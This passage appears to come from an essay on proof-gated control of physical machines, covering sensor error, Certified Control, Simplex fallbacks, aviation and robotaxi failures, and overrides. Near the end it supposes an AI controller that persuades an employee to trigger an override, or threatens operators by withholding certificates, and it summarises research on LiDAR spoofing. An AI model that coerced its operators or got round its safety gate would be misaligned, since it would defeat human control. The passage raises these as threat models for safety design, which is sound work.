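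Changes to the machine affect all three kinds of certificate. If a heavier gripper lengthens the robot's stopping distance, the model behind every proof is out of date. ModelPlex may detect the difference at run time, but someone still has to measure the new stopping distance and prove the rule again.

Unlike a command gate, a whole-controller proof can also show that the robot finishes its task by a deadline, or that it never reaches a state in which the gate would reject every command except stopping. Such proofs are most practical for small programs that rarely change. The fast loops that steer a robot along a certified trajectory are good candidates, because a trajectory certificate is of little use unless those loops keep the robot within its limits. The learned planner above them can then change every week, as long as a gate checks each trajectory it proposes.

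## Sensor readings and state estimates as premises of the proof

Even if the behavior of physical systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", as Tegmark and Omohundro hold, a model of the cart has to start from a sensor reading. If that reading is wrong, a proof based on it can still be valid.

Suppose the cart's position sensor has slipped and reads 0.5 meters short, showing 9.0 meters when the cart is at 9.5. The cart is moving at 2 m/s, and the controller requests an acceleration of 1 m/s². With the 0.05-second delay assumed earlier, that command is safe from any position up to 9.144 meters. Since 9.0 is below the limit, the proof is valid and the checker accepts it. When the command ends, the cart is at 9.805 meters, moving at 2.1 m/s. The next reading, 9.305 meters, is past the limit, so the gate blocks further acceleration. Even if the cart then brakes immediately, it hits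 the wall at about 1.7 m/s.

The device has to guard against false premises, because a stricter checker wouldn't have prevented the crash. It can allow for errors of a known size, require evidence that is hard to fake, or compare several sensors.

### Allowing for measurement error

If the manufacturer guarantees that the cart's position sensor is never off by more than 0.05 meters, the proof must hold for every position within 0.05 meters of the reading, so the highest reading at which the cart may accelerate drops from 9.144 to 9.094 meters.

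*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains a machine-checked proof of the same rule for a robot driving among moving obstacles. If the robot's position may be off by Δ, the required distance grows by Δ. A speed error matters more at high speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the cart's speed reading may be 0.1 m/s too low, the limit drops by 6.9 centimeters at 2 m/s and by 4.4 centimeters at 1 m/s.

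These proofs cover every error within the stated range, however unlikely, but none outside it. Sensor makers often publish a typical error instead of a maximum. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, about 1.2% of readings are off by more than 5 centimeters. At ten readings a second, that happens about once every eight seconds. Errors exceed a 10-centimeter margin about once every two days, so a designer who uses such a margin can establish only a probability of safety.

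A series of readings can reveal a fault that a single reading can't. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, consider an aircraft that measures the speed of another aircraft, which their model takes to be constant. Each reading may be off by 0.1 in the model's units, so two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. Suppose three consecutive readings are 0.42, 0.54 and 0.66. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one detects no fault, but the first and third readings differ by 0.24, which is more than measurement error allows if the speed is constant.

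Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor keeps a running range of possible speeds. The first reading implies a speed between 0.32 and 0.52 and the second implies one between 0.44 and 0.64, so the speed must lie between 0.44 and 0.52. The third reading implies a speed of at least 0.56. No constant speed is consistent with all three readings, so the monitor raises an alarm. When the sensor works properly, the range tends to shrink as readings accumulate, so the controller can also operate with a smaller margin.

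This method would not have caught the cart's slipped sensor, because a constant error of 0.5 meters produces consistent readings. Mitsch and Platzer assume in their proofs that the sensor stays within its stated error, and they leave faulty sensors to methods that combine several instruments.

A sensor fault can also produce a reading that fits no permitted state. The obligation that Ciliberto and colleagues define covers every state that fits the reading and satisfies the constraint. Suppose a faulty sensor shows 9.7 meters at 2 m/s. The cart needs 0.5 meters to stop, so no state with that reading satisfies the constraint. Because there are no states to cover, the controller can prove the obligation for any command, including "accelerate". Their theorem assumes that the models include everything that can occur, and a broken sensor violates that assumption. A device should therefore refuse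 every proof unless at least one permitted state fits its readings.

### The difficulty of checking perception

A position sensor produces a number, but a self-driving car's perception software has to work out from camera images or laser measurements whether anything is in the way. That software often includes neural networks too large and too loosely specified to verify.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, address this problem. Conventional safety monitors usually take the output of perception as given, which puts the perception software in the trusted base. One remedy would be to give the monitor a simpler perception system of its own. Jackson and colleagues considered this and concluded that it wouldn't work for cars, because the monitor would need three properties that seem to conflict:

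- It must be verifiable, meaning simple enough for someone to prove it correct.
- It must be tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk.
- It must be sensitive, meaning that it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

Their example is driving in snow with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Many pulses bounce off snowflakes close to the car. A simple monitor might brake whenever 10% of the points are too close, but it would miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. If the designer lowers the threshold enough to catch the motorcycle, the car may brake for snow on an empty road. An algorithm that distinguishes snow from motorcycles could avoid both errors, but it would be harder to verify.

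Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a crash, so it isn't fully sensitive. A monitor based on the following-distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system. Jackson and colleagues still consider such monitors useful, though insufficient. Their claim that the three properties conflict is a judgment about how complex perception has to be. A slow vehicle in a closed warehouse might be an exception, since it never has to handle snow.

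### The LiDAR certificate

In Certified Control, the controller does the difficult perception and gives the checker a selection of raw measurements as evidence. A LiDAR point shows that the straight line from the scanner to the point of reflection was clear. Enough points beyond the car's stopping distance, closely spaced across the lane, therefore show that the lane is free of large obstacles. The scanner is meant to sign its measurements, so the controller can leave points out but can't invent them.

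To handle snow, the controller labels points with unusually few neighbors as snowflakes and omits them. It arranges the remaining points in horizontal rows and adds the stopping distance, the edges of the lane and the largest permitted gaps between points. The checker then makes three tests:

1. Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
2. The points span the lane from side to side, and the rows span it from top to bottom.
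3. No gap between neighboring points or rows is larger than permitted.

For a lane 3.5 meters wide and a space 1.5 meters high, with points at most 10 centimeters apart in rows at most 15 centimeters apart, the certificate needs about 400 points. A solid box 20 centimeters wide and 30 centimeters tall, standing within the stopping distance, would block at least one of the 400 lines. The point on that line would be too close and fail the first test. If the controller omitted the point, the gap would fail the third test. An untrusted controller can therefore be allowed to choose the evidence, because omitting the points that reveal an obstacle also removes the evidence that the lane is clear.

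Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model race car, with confetti-like pieces of paper as snow. The controller left out the points that had hit paper, and the checker accepted the certificate when the lane was otherwise clear. They then made the controller wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The checker rejected the certificate because the missing points left gaps. These tests were demonstrations, and the team published no error rates. The checker assumed that the car was always at top speed, because the car couldn't measure its own speed accurately enough.

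### Code size and proof

The checker has 32 lines of code, and the controller's part has 2,162, almost 70 times as many. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those lines. The other 98 were written specifically to build the certificate, and they are only about three times as many as the checker has. Counting the libraries is fair because a bug in one could cause errors in a monitor that used it. The difference would be much larger if the controller included neural networks.

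The checker is this simple partly because the researchers moved work out of it. An early version sorted the points itself. In the later version, the controller sends them already sorted, so the checker only has to compare neighboring points, and nobody has to trust Python's sorting function.

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the later version of the checker follows its specification. They also had to show that the specification rules out obstacles. The central step is that if neighboring points along a line are never more than a certain distance apart, any segment longer than that distance contains at least one of them. They proved this by hand too, and the automated solver Z3 found no counterexample for any number of points from 3 to 99.

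One claim outside the machine-checked step appears to be slightly wrong. Points may lie a little above or below the stated height of their row, and the researchers claim to rule out any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than the row spacing plus this deviation. With rows 15 centimeters apart and a deviation of 2 centimeters, that means anything taller than 17 centimeters. But if the upper row's points are all 2 centimeters too high and the lower row's are all 2 centimeters too low, the gap is 19 centimeters, and an obstacle 18 centimeters tall could fit into it. Counting the deviation twice fixes the claim. The mistake is harmless in practice, but it shows that the step from the specification to the physical requirement needs as much checking as the code.

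### What the LiDAR certificate leaves open

The trusted base still includes the checker, the sensors, the low-level controls and the actuators. The designers must also choose sensible limits for the gaps, since a tall pole thinner than the permitted gap can stand in the lane without causing any test to fail. The argument about gaps also assumes solid obstacles, so a controller might get a certificate accepted in front of a wire fence by selecting the points whose laser pulses passed between the wires and dropping the rest as snow.

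The certificate also can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same shape. It describes the lane only at the moment of the scan, so it doesn't cover a child who runs in afterward. Covering the child would require an assumption about how fast people move, as with the robot's hand and the approaching person. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules such as those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to the certificates.

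They also point out that refusing a safe action can be risky. A car that brakes unnecessarily on a highway may cause an accident.

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes Certified Control as a variation of Simplex, an older design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one. Unlike Certified Control, Simplex normally trusts the perception software.

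### Camera evidence for lane lines

Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane lines, which LiDAR alone can't establish. The controller sends the camera image along with curves for the left and right lines. The checker tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses conventional image processing to check whether the image shows painted lines along the curves.

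They tested it on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The checker caught several cases in which openpilot had misplaced the lane lines, though openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds each time. It also rejected correct lane lines when other cars hid them or the paint had faded. A check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a car that has to plan about ten times a second. The checker has 325 lines of code, about a third the length of a simple lane-finding program they wrote for comparison. They haven't proved the checker correct.

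A camera image is weaker evidence than LiDAR points because a bright pixel doesn't show what is physically there. Sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, and a car that follows it may steer into the barrier. Jackson and colleagues therefore designed a third certificate, which adds LiDAR points along each supposed line so that the checker can test whether they lie on the ground. In a test with one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, the checker rejected the raised one. But the controller sends the checker the ground's position without evidence, so the ground-finding software is back in the trusted base.

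### Train signs

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, applied the idea to trains moving around a rail yard in Germany. They used three signs that contain the same pair of semicircles at different angles. Sh0 means stop, and Sh1 and Wn7 permit the train to pass. Mistaking something else for a permission sign could cause a collision.

A neural network finds a sign and sends the checker the image, the name of the sign and its location in the image. The checker looks for two separate shapes of similar size and orientation. Their angle must lie within 18 degrees of the expected value, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

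Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs. A false detection means the network reported a sign incorrectly.

| Network | False detections without checker | With checker | Correct detections without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3.2 million parameters) | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Medium (11.2 million) | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
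| Large (25.9 million) | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The checker removed almost every false detection, along with 10% to 15% of the correct ones. It took about 0.7 milliseconds per sign, compared with 2 to 8 for the network. The images were made by pasting altered pictures of signs onto scenes from train rides, so results on real tracks could be worse. Roßbach and Leuschel haven't yet verified their checker.

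Even without the checker, the networks found only 52% to 61% of the signs, and a checker can't restore a sign that the network missed. The certificate therefore protects the train only if the train can't move without one for Sh1 or Wn7, because a missed sign then merely makes it wait. If the train instead keeps going unless it detects a stop sign, a missed Sh0 is dangerous.

### What a signature on a reading shows

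Certified Control depends on signed readings, because the data pass through the untrusted controller before reaching the checker. The race car's LiDAR points weren't signed, but Jackson and colleagues measured how long signing would take. With a secret key shared between the scanner and the checker, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds. Ed25519, a modern public-key scheme, took 18.1 milliseconds, and the older RSA took 506. A certificate with 400 points would need about 6 milliseconds with the shared key and 72 with Ed25519.

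The researchers built signing into a version of the lane-line system that used stored dashcam images in place of a live camera. At startup, the simulated sensor creates a key pair and sends the public key to the checker. It then adds a timestamp to each image and signs both. The checker rejects an image if the signature is wrong, if an earlier image had a later timestamp, or if the image is more than 0.8 seconds old. The system caught all four of the malicious controllers the researchers wrote, which proposed false lane lines, altered images or timestamps, sent old images, or sent nothing.

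A reading within the age limit can still be out of date. In 0.8 seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 24 meters, so the safety argument has to include that distance. For LiDAR, each point needs its own timestamp or some other link to a particular scan. Otherwise the controller could fill the space in front of an obstacle with genuine points recorded when the road was clear.

A valid signature shows where a reading came from and that nobody has changed it, but not that it is correct, as with the car computer that sends a miscalculated brake pressure. Ciliberto and colleagues make a similar distinction about a trading agent. A recorded price quote is accurate if the service gave that price at that time, whatever the price is now. In the same way, "the sensor read 9.0 meters at noon" can be true and properly signed while the cart is at 9.5 meters.

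Jackson and colleagues mention a design that wouldn't need signatures for this purpose. The controller would send only the directions in which to look, and the checker would measure the distances with its own sensor. The controller would then never handle the measurements, but the checker's sensor could still be wrong.

### Deceiving the sensor

An attacker who can't forge a sensor's signature can try to feed the sensor a false physical signal, which is called spoofing. The sensor then signs the false reading like any other. For example, a radio transmitter can imitate navigation satellites, and a laser can imitate reflections from an object that isn't there.

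In 2020 Jiachen Sun and colleagues tested spoofed LiDAR points against several neural networks that detect vehicles. The attack made the networks report a nonexistent vehicle about 80% of the time on average. They also proposed a defense that relies on solid objects blocking the laser. If the laser passes through a supposed car, the car is probably fake. This defense reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5%, and a network designed to use the same clue reduced it to about 2.3%. A fake obstacle makes a car stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous in some traffic.

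Hiding a real obstacle is worse, and in 2023 Yulong Cao and colleagues reported an attack that did this from outside a moving vehicle. In 92.7% of their attempts, it removed at least 90% of an obstacle's points from the scan. An obstacle detector would probably miss the obstacle. With the LiDAR certificate, the missing points leave gaps and the checker refuses the command. To get the command accepted, the attacker would have to make the scanner record false distant points across the whole obstacle. Nobody seems to have tested Certified Control against such an attack, so this advantage is only an inference from the design.

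Some newer scanners vary the timing of their laser pulses or give them a recognizable pattern, which lets them discard many false echoes. In a 2024 study, Takami Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDAR models and found that these features make it much harder to insert a false object, but the team could still hide real objects from some of the newer models. The defenses make attacks harder but do not establish the maximum error that a proof would need.

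### Two sensors and the Boeing 737 MAX

A second sensor can reveal an error that a single one can't. The best-known case of failing to use one is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and they tend to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that automatically lowers the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. Too high an angle can make the wing stall and lose lift. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the plane has two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

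Fortune (2018) reported that the captain's sensor showed an angle more than 20 degrees higher than the first officer's. MCAS acted on the captain's sensor and pushed the nose down. The pilots pulled it up again, and MCAS repeated the command more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea. The same fault had appeared on a flight the day before. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2019), a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit seems to have been crucial in helping that crew.

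According to Bellamy (2019), Indonesia's final accident report attributes the crash to a combination of the misaligned sensor, gaps in pilot reporting and training, design flaws in MCAS, and weak oversight of its certification. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, after MCAS again acted on a false angle-of-attack reading.

MCAS wasn't proof-gated, but a gate with a poor specification would have allowed the same commands. If the rule had been "lower the nose only if the measured angle of attack is too high", the false reading would have satisfied it, and each command could have had its own valid certificate. Discarding used certificates wouldn't have helped, since the next false reading would have supported a new one.

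A specification that required agreement between the sensors would have stopped the commands. If each sensor is accurate to within 1 degree, no true angle is consistent with readings more than 20 degrees apart. The device can then detect that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which one. According to Code7700, a private aviation website, many older planes respond to this by ceasing to push the nose down and alerting the pilot that the sensors disagree.

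Limiting how far MCAS could move the tail surface in total would also have helped, because such a limit doesn't depend on the angle sensors. Boeing's revised software includes both kinds of protection. It compares the two sensors and stays inactive if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, it acts only once for each high reading, and it never moves the tail farther than the pilots can counter with the control column. After the Indonesian report, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) quoted Boeing saying the changes would prevent these conditions "from ever happening again". Two sensors can't support a claim that strong, because both can fail together.

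### Failures that affect every sensor

Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 10,000 hours, and a failure matters only if both fail within the same hour. If the failures are independent, the chance is 1 in 100 million per hour. If 5% of failures have a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a bad repair procedure, the chance is about 1 in 200,000 per hour, 500 times higher. Adding a third sensor of the same kind hardly lowers this chance.

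Shared failures can also defeat a majority vote. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off the coast of France during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. French investigators found that water had entered two of its three angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the plane without protecting the sensors. The water froze during the flight, and both sensors stuck at almost the same angle. The flight computers used the readings from the two that agreed and rejected the third sensor, which was working.

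Two-out-of-three voting relies on agreement as evidence of accuracy, but sensors with a shared fault can agree on a wrong reading. An attacker who can spoof one LiDAR unit can probably spoof an identical unit beside it. Sensors that work on different principles are better protected. The cart could measure its position with a laser and by counting wheel turns. Dust may disturb the laser and a wet rail may make the wheels slip, but neither is likely to shift both readings by the same 0.5 meters.

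## What the device does when no valid certificate arrives

A proof-gated device can lack a valid certificate for four reasons. The command may be unsafe, so no proof exists. A proof may exist, but the controller may not find it in time. The proof may arrive after its validity window, the period during which the device may use it. Or the connection may fail, so nothing arrives.

The device can recognize an expired proof, because each proof refers to a numbered view. But a rejected proof doesn't show that the command was unsafe, and when no proof arrives, the device can't tell whether the controller is still searching for one, has crashed or has lost its connection. It therefore needs a fallback behavior that requires no certificate and is safe in all these cases.

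### Leaving a way out

Zheng and colleagues point out that withholding a new command keeps a robot safe only if the robot can still stop safely from its current state. The gate must therefore ensure, before accepting each command, that the fallback will still work afterwards.

The cart's basic inequality checks that the cart can still stop in time after a command ends, but it assumes that the brakes work at once. At 2 m/s, it allows "accelerate at 1 m/s²" at any position up to 9.244 meters. The cart is moving at 2.1 m/s when the command ends. If the brakes take 0.05 seconds to engage, it rolls another 0.105 meters before it starts to slow, so the limit falls to 9.139 meters.

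A gate that still used the old limit would accept the command at 9.2 meters. If no further certificate arrived, the cart would reach 9.405 meters, roll on to 9.51, start braking with 0.49 meters left and hit the wall at 0.7 m/s. The one certificate the gate accepted was valid, but the model left out the time the fallback needs.

The designer also has to decide how long the device should wait. If 99.99% of certificates arrive in time, a cart that needs ten a second misses one about every 17 minutes, and braking each time would make it work poorly. It could instead hold its speed for one more step before braking. If misses are independent, two in a row happen about once every 116 days. But at 2.1 m/s the cart travels 0.21 meters during the extra step, which lowers the limit to 8.929 meters. Waiting also helps little when the connection is down, because the next certificates will be missed too.

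### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers worked on this problem before anyone proposed to gate motors with proofs. Their best-known answer is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw (2008). It pairs a simple, verified controller with a complex one that performs well but that nobody can verify. A decision module chooses which one controls the machine.

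Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not change them, and a timer limits how long it may run. If its output arrives in time and is in order, the system uses it. Otherwise the slow program does the sorting, so the result is always sorted and usually arrives quickly.

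For machines, the check concerns the future, because the simple controller can rescue the machine only from certain states, called the recovery region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this region as a set of safe states from which the simple controller keeps the machine inside the set forever. If the cart's simple controller brakes fully and the brakes work at once, the region contains every state with *x* + *v*²/8 ≤ 10.

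The switching rule has to act before the machine leaves this region. A common method shrinks the region by the largest change that could happen in one control step. At 2 m/s, the maximum acceleration in the cart's model, 3 m/s², uses up 0.376 meters of room in a step, so the brakes would take over at 9.124 meters. That is too cautious if the controller is only holding its speed, which is safe up to 9.3 meters. The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts the state the requested command would lead to and switches only if that state is outside the region. A proof gate makes the same test but requires the controller to supply the argument.

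The decision module waits for a minimum time before it returns control to the complex controller. If it returned control as soon as the cart was back inside the region, the complex controller could accelerate straight back to the boundary, and the cart would jerk as control switched back and forth. In some systems, such switching can cause instability even though each controller is stable alone.

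Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is complex and optimizes flight over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the plane within the range that the secondary one can handle.

Simplex protects against a bad complex controller and little else. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, adds that a physical failure can change how the machine behaves, so that the recovery region no longer fits it. For example, a cart with worn brakes has a smaller recovery region than its designers calculated.

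If the region is too small, the device stays safe, but the simple controller takes over when it doesn't need to. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce these unnecessary takeovers by calculating regions in advance for different conditions and combining the ones that currently apply. Their decision module can also choose among several simple controllers. In their tests the module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, and a device with deadlines has to allow for the worst case.

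### Storing the last safe plan

Simplex requires a simple controller that has been proved safe, which many machines don't have. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its device accepts a command only as the first step of a plan that ends safely, and it keeps the rest of the plan in memory.

Suppose the cart, with its slow brakes, is at 9.1 meters and moving at 2 m/s. The controller sends the plan "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake and keep the brakes on" as its certificate. The device simulates the plan, finds that the cart stops at 9.961 meters, stores the plan as its fallback and accelerates. If an acceptable new plan arrives during that tenth of a second, it replaces the old one. If no plan arrives, or the new plan fails the check or takes too long to check, the device continues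 with the stored plan and brakes.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the untrusted controllers send, provided that it starts with a safe plan and its checker accepts only safe ones. When the checker rejects a new plan, the machine follows the rest of the last accepted one, which is also safe. In their simulations, unchecked neural networks flying a group of F-16s caused a collision. With stored plans to fall back on, 15 planes crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

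The last command in a plan repeats forever, so the plan must end in a state the machine can maintain. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could stop at the roadside, a drone could land, and fixed-wing aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. Circling is safe only until the fuel runs out, but a model that leaves out fuel would not show this.

### Fallbacks that work while the machine waits

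A fallback may itself need a fallback. In work by Eberhart and colleagues, for example, a car pulls over or at least keeps its distance. They developed a logic for proving such chains safe. Each rule specifies the assumptions about other cars, when the maneuver may start, what it achieves and what stays true throughout. The logic can also describe a maneuver that breaks off the moment its assumption fails. Two maneuvers can be connected safely only if the second can start from any state in which the first might break off.

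This excludes some maneuvers that would normally end well. With the sample values given earlier, the following-distance rule requires about 34 meters between two cars traveling at 20 m/s. If a pull-over maneuver brings the car within 25 meters of the one in front, the rule can't guarantee a safe response if the front car brakes then. The car must take a different route to the shoulder or slow down first.

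Ciliberto and colleagues give the same job to the Airlock's control step. In each step the Airlock waits, corrects the situation or closes the contract. Someone has to prove once, before the contract starts, that in every permitted state at least one of these choices is safe. After that, the control step needs no new proofs, so it keeps working while the agent looks for one.

For example, the agent that rents computers must keep 30 of its 1,000 euros in reserve while its jobs run, to cover a shutdown of up to 15 minutes. If each control step waits one minute and that can cost 2 euros, the Airlock may wait only while the bill is at most 968 euros. Above that, it stops the jobs but leaves the contract open. If the contract must end by 6:00 p.m., the Airlock also cannot start another minute of waiting after 5:44. After that, it stops the jobs and closes the contract.

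A cart could use the same rule. If its brakes worked instantly, it could safely hold a speed of 2 m/s for another 0.05 seconds from any position up to 9.4 meters. Past that point, the control step would brake the cart, whether or not a proof was on its way.

### When stopping is safe

Most fallbacks described so far end with the machine stopped. That works for a 3D printer, which can switch off its heater and lose only the part it was making. It usually works for a lathe too, but the lathe can't cut power to everything at once, because the chuck, the clamp that holds the spinning metal, has to keep its grip until the spindle has stopped.

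When no valid certificate arrives, a car can stop harmlessly in a parking lot but not in the fast lane of a motorway. Handing control to the person in the driver's seat isn't reliable either. Jackson and colleagues call this problematic because people who only monitor a machine become less attentive.

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs another fallback. Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull maneuver, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Shutting down a system in flight can be disastrous. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, a number in the guidance system's software grew too large and the system switched itself off, after which the rocket veered off course and broke up. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can be certain the flight would have succeeded if the software had ignored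 the error.

A ventilator that stops can kill a patient within minutes, so its fallback would have to be a breathing pattern that a doctor has approved in advance, along with an alarm. A nuclear reactor should stop the chain reaction but keep cooling the fuel. Right after a shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat, or about 180 megawatts in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down after the earthquake as designed, but three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

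The safe fallback can differ even between two uses of the same machine. Sha discusses infusion pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers such as morphine, which can be lethal in large doses. Refusing a dose leaves the patient in pain but alive. If the same pump is delivering a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, stopping it could be fatal. The fallback for a proof-gated pump would therefore have to depend on which drug it contains.

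### Two robotaxi failures in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her and came to a stop. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the taxi then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

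Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it clears the road. Cruise recalled 950 cars and told the federal road safety regulator that its software could try to pull over after a crash when the car should stay where it was. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the accident, and the company eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

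The taxi wasn't proof-gated, but a proof-gated taxi whose fallback was to pull over could have done the same. A fallback runs without a fresh certificate, so its safety proof has to cover every state in which it might start. For a pull-over, that proof would have to assume that nobody is under the car. The device would need sensors to confirm this, and it would have to stay put whenever they couldn't.

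Waymo's cars had the opposite problem two years later. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late. Cars waited at intersections, some in the middle, with their hazard lights flashing. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

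Mass Transit (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. The company paused service at 6:00, told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. It later announced a software update to give the cars more information about regional outages (company statement in Smart Cities Dive).

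A Waymo waiting for confirmation is much like a device waiting for a certificate. One waiting car is a small nuisance, but the trouble came when a shared cause made many cars wait together. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 50. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and each new request waits 5 minutes for an answer. Testing the fallback on one car at a time would not reveal this backlog.

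A stopped car can become a hazard over time. In July 2026, Waymos idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck at flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

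After the 2025 outage, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". A certificate for a single car couldn't supply that proof, which would have to cover the whole fleet, the remote staff and the mobile network.

### Who may override the gate

The case for an override is that no specification anticipates every emergency, and a person on the spot may know something that the model leaves out. If a robotaxi stalls in front of a burning building, a firefighter will want to move it immediately, but smoke and hoses may keep the controller from ever proving that the car can move safely. The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew flying the same 737 MAX saved it by switching off the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down.

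The argument against an override is that it lets someone move the actuator without a proof. An intruder could steal the credentials for it, and an AI system that can't forge a certificate might persuade an employee to press the button. Workers would also soon override a robot out of habit if it refused safe tasks as often as the GeoDiff planner did with a 5-second deadline.

Aircraft makers have settled this question differently. In normal operation, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners don't let pilots exceed certain limits, such as the maximum angle of attack. The Boeing 777 makes it harder to exceed its limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can do so. Both have good safety records, so the records alone don't show which approach is better.

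The answer also depends on what the override does. Where stopping is safe, anyone nearby should be able to stop the machine, since the button only triggers the fallback. Moving it without a certificate should be more restricted. International safety standards for factory robots already provide a suitable model. A worker who guides a robot by hand at close range has to hold down a special switch, and the robot moves no faster than 0.25 m/s. At that speed the cart needs only 8 millimeters to stop, plus about 13 while its slow brakes engage. If the motor's electronics enforce the speed limit, the override keeps most of the protection without a certificate.

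Requiring the person to be physically present also limits how many vehicles a misused override can affect. The firefighter could use a key in the car, which works on one vehicle at a time. An internet override would have helped Waymo's staff clear the streets faster, but someone who broke into it could move the entire fleet.

### Blocking certificates on purpose

An attacker who can't forge a certificate may still be able to stop valid ones from arriving by jamming the radio link, overloading the computer that searches for proofs, or projecting a false obstacle into a sensor's view so that no proof exists. The controller can do this most easily, by sending nothing. An AI system that controlled a factory or a power plant could threaten to withhold certificates unless its operators met its demands, and the gate wouldn't help because it can only refuse commands.

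An attacker can also target the checker. In the Airlock, a new request cancels the check of the previous one. This is harmless in the original design, where only the isolated agent can send requests. If a device took requests from a network, an intruder could keep sending worthless ones and prevent the check of any valid proof from finishing. Verifying a signature before starting the check would block requests from anyone without the key, but not from a compromised controller that has it.

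Critics can fairly say that proof-gating makes a shutdown easier to cause. To keep moving, an ordinary cart needs only a working controller, while a gated one also needs a prover that finishes in time and a checker that runs. An attacker can predict the shutdown and choose when to trigger it, perhaps stopping a fleet of cars during an evacuation.

Defenders can reply that cutting the link to an ordinary remote-controlled machine can disable it too, and that an attacker who takes over its controller can steer it into a crowd. For most machines, a forced stop does much less harm than that. Designers can also make forced stops harder to cause by placing the prover inside the machine, so that there is no radio link to jam, or by using plans that cover several seconds of motion.

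The critics are right about machines that can't safely stop, unless they have a fallback good enough to run for a long time. A ventilator that fell back to an approved breathing pattern would keep the patient alive while someone repaired the connection, and the attack would mainly prevent fine adjustments. For a fleet of cars, the fallback has to remain acceptable when every car uses it at once, at a moment an attacker chose.

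## Where the check sits and how it can be bypassed

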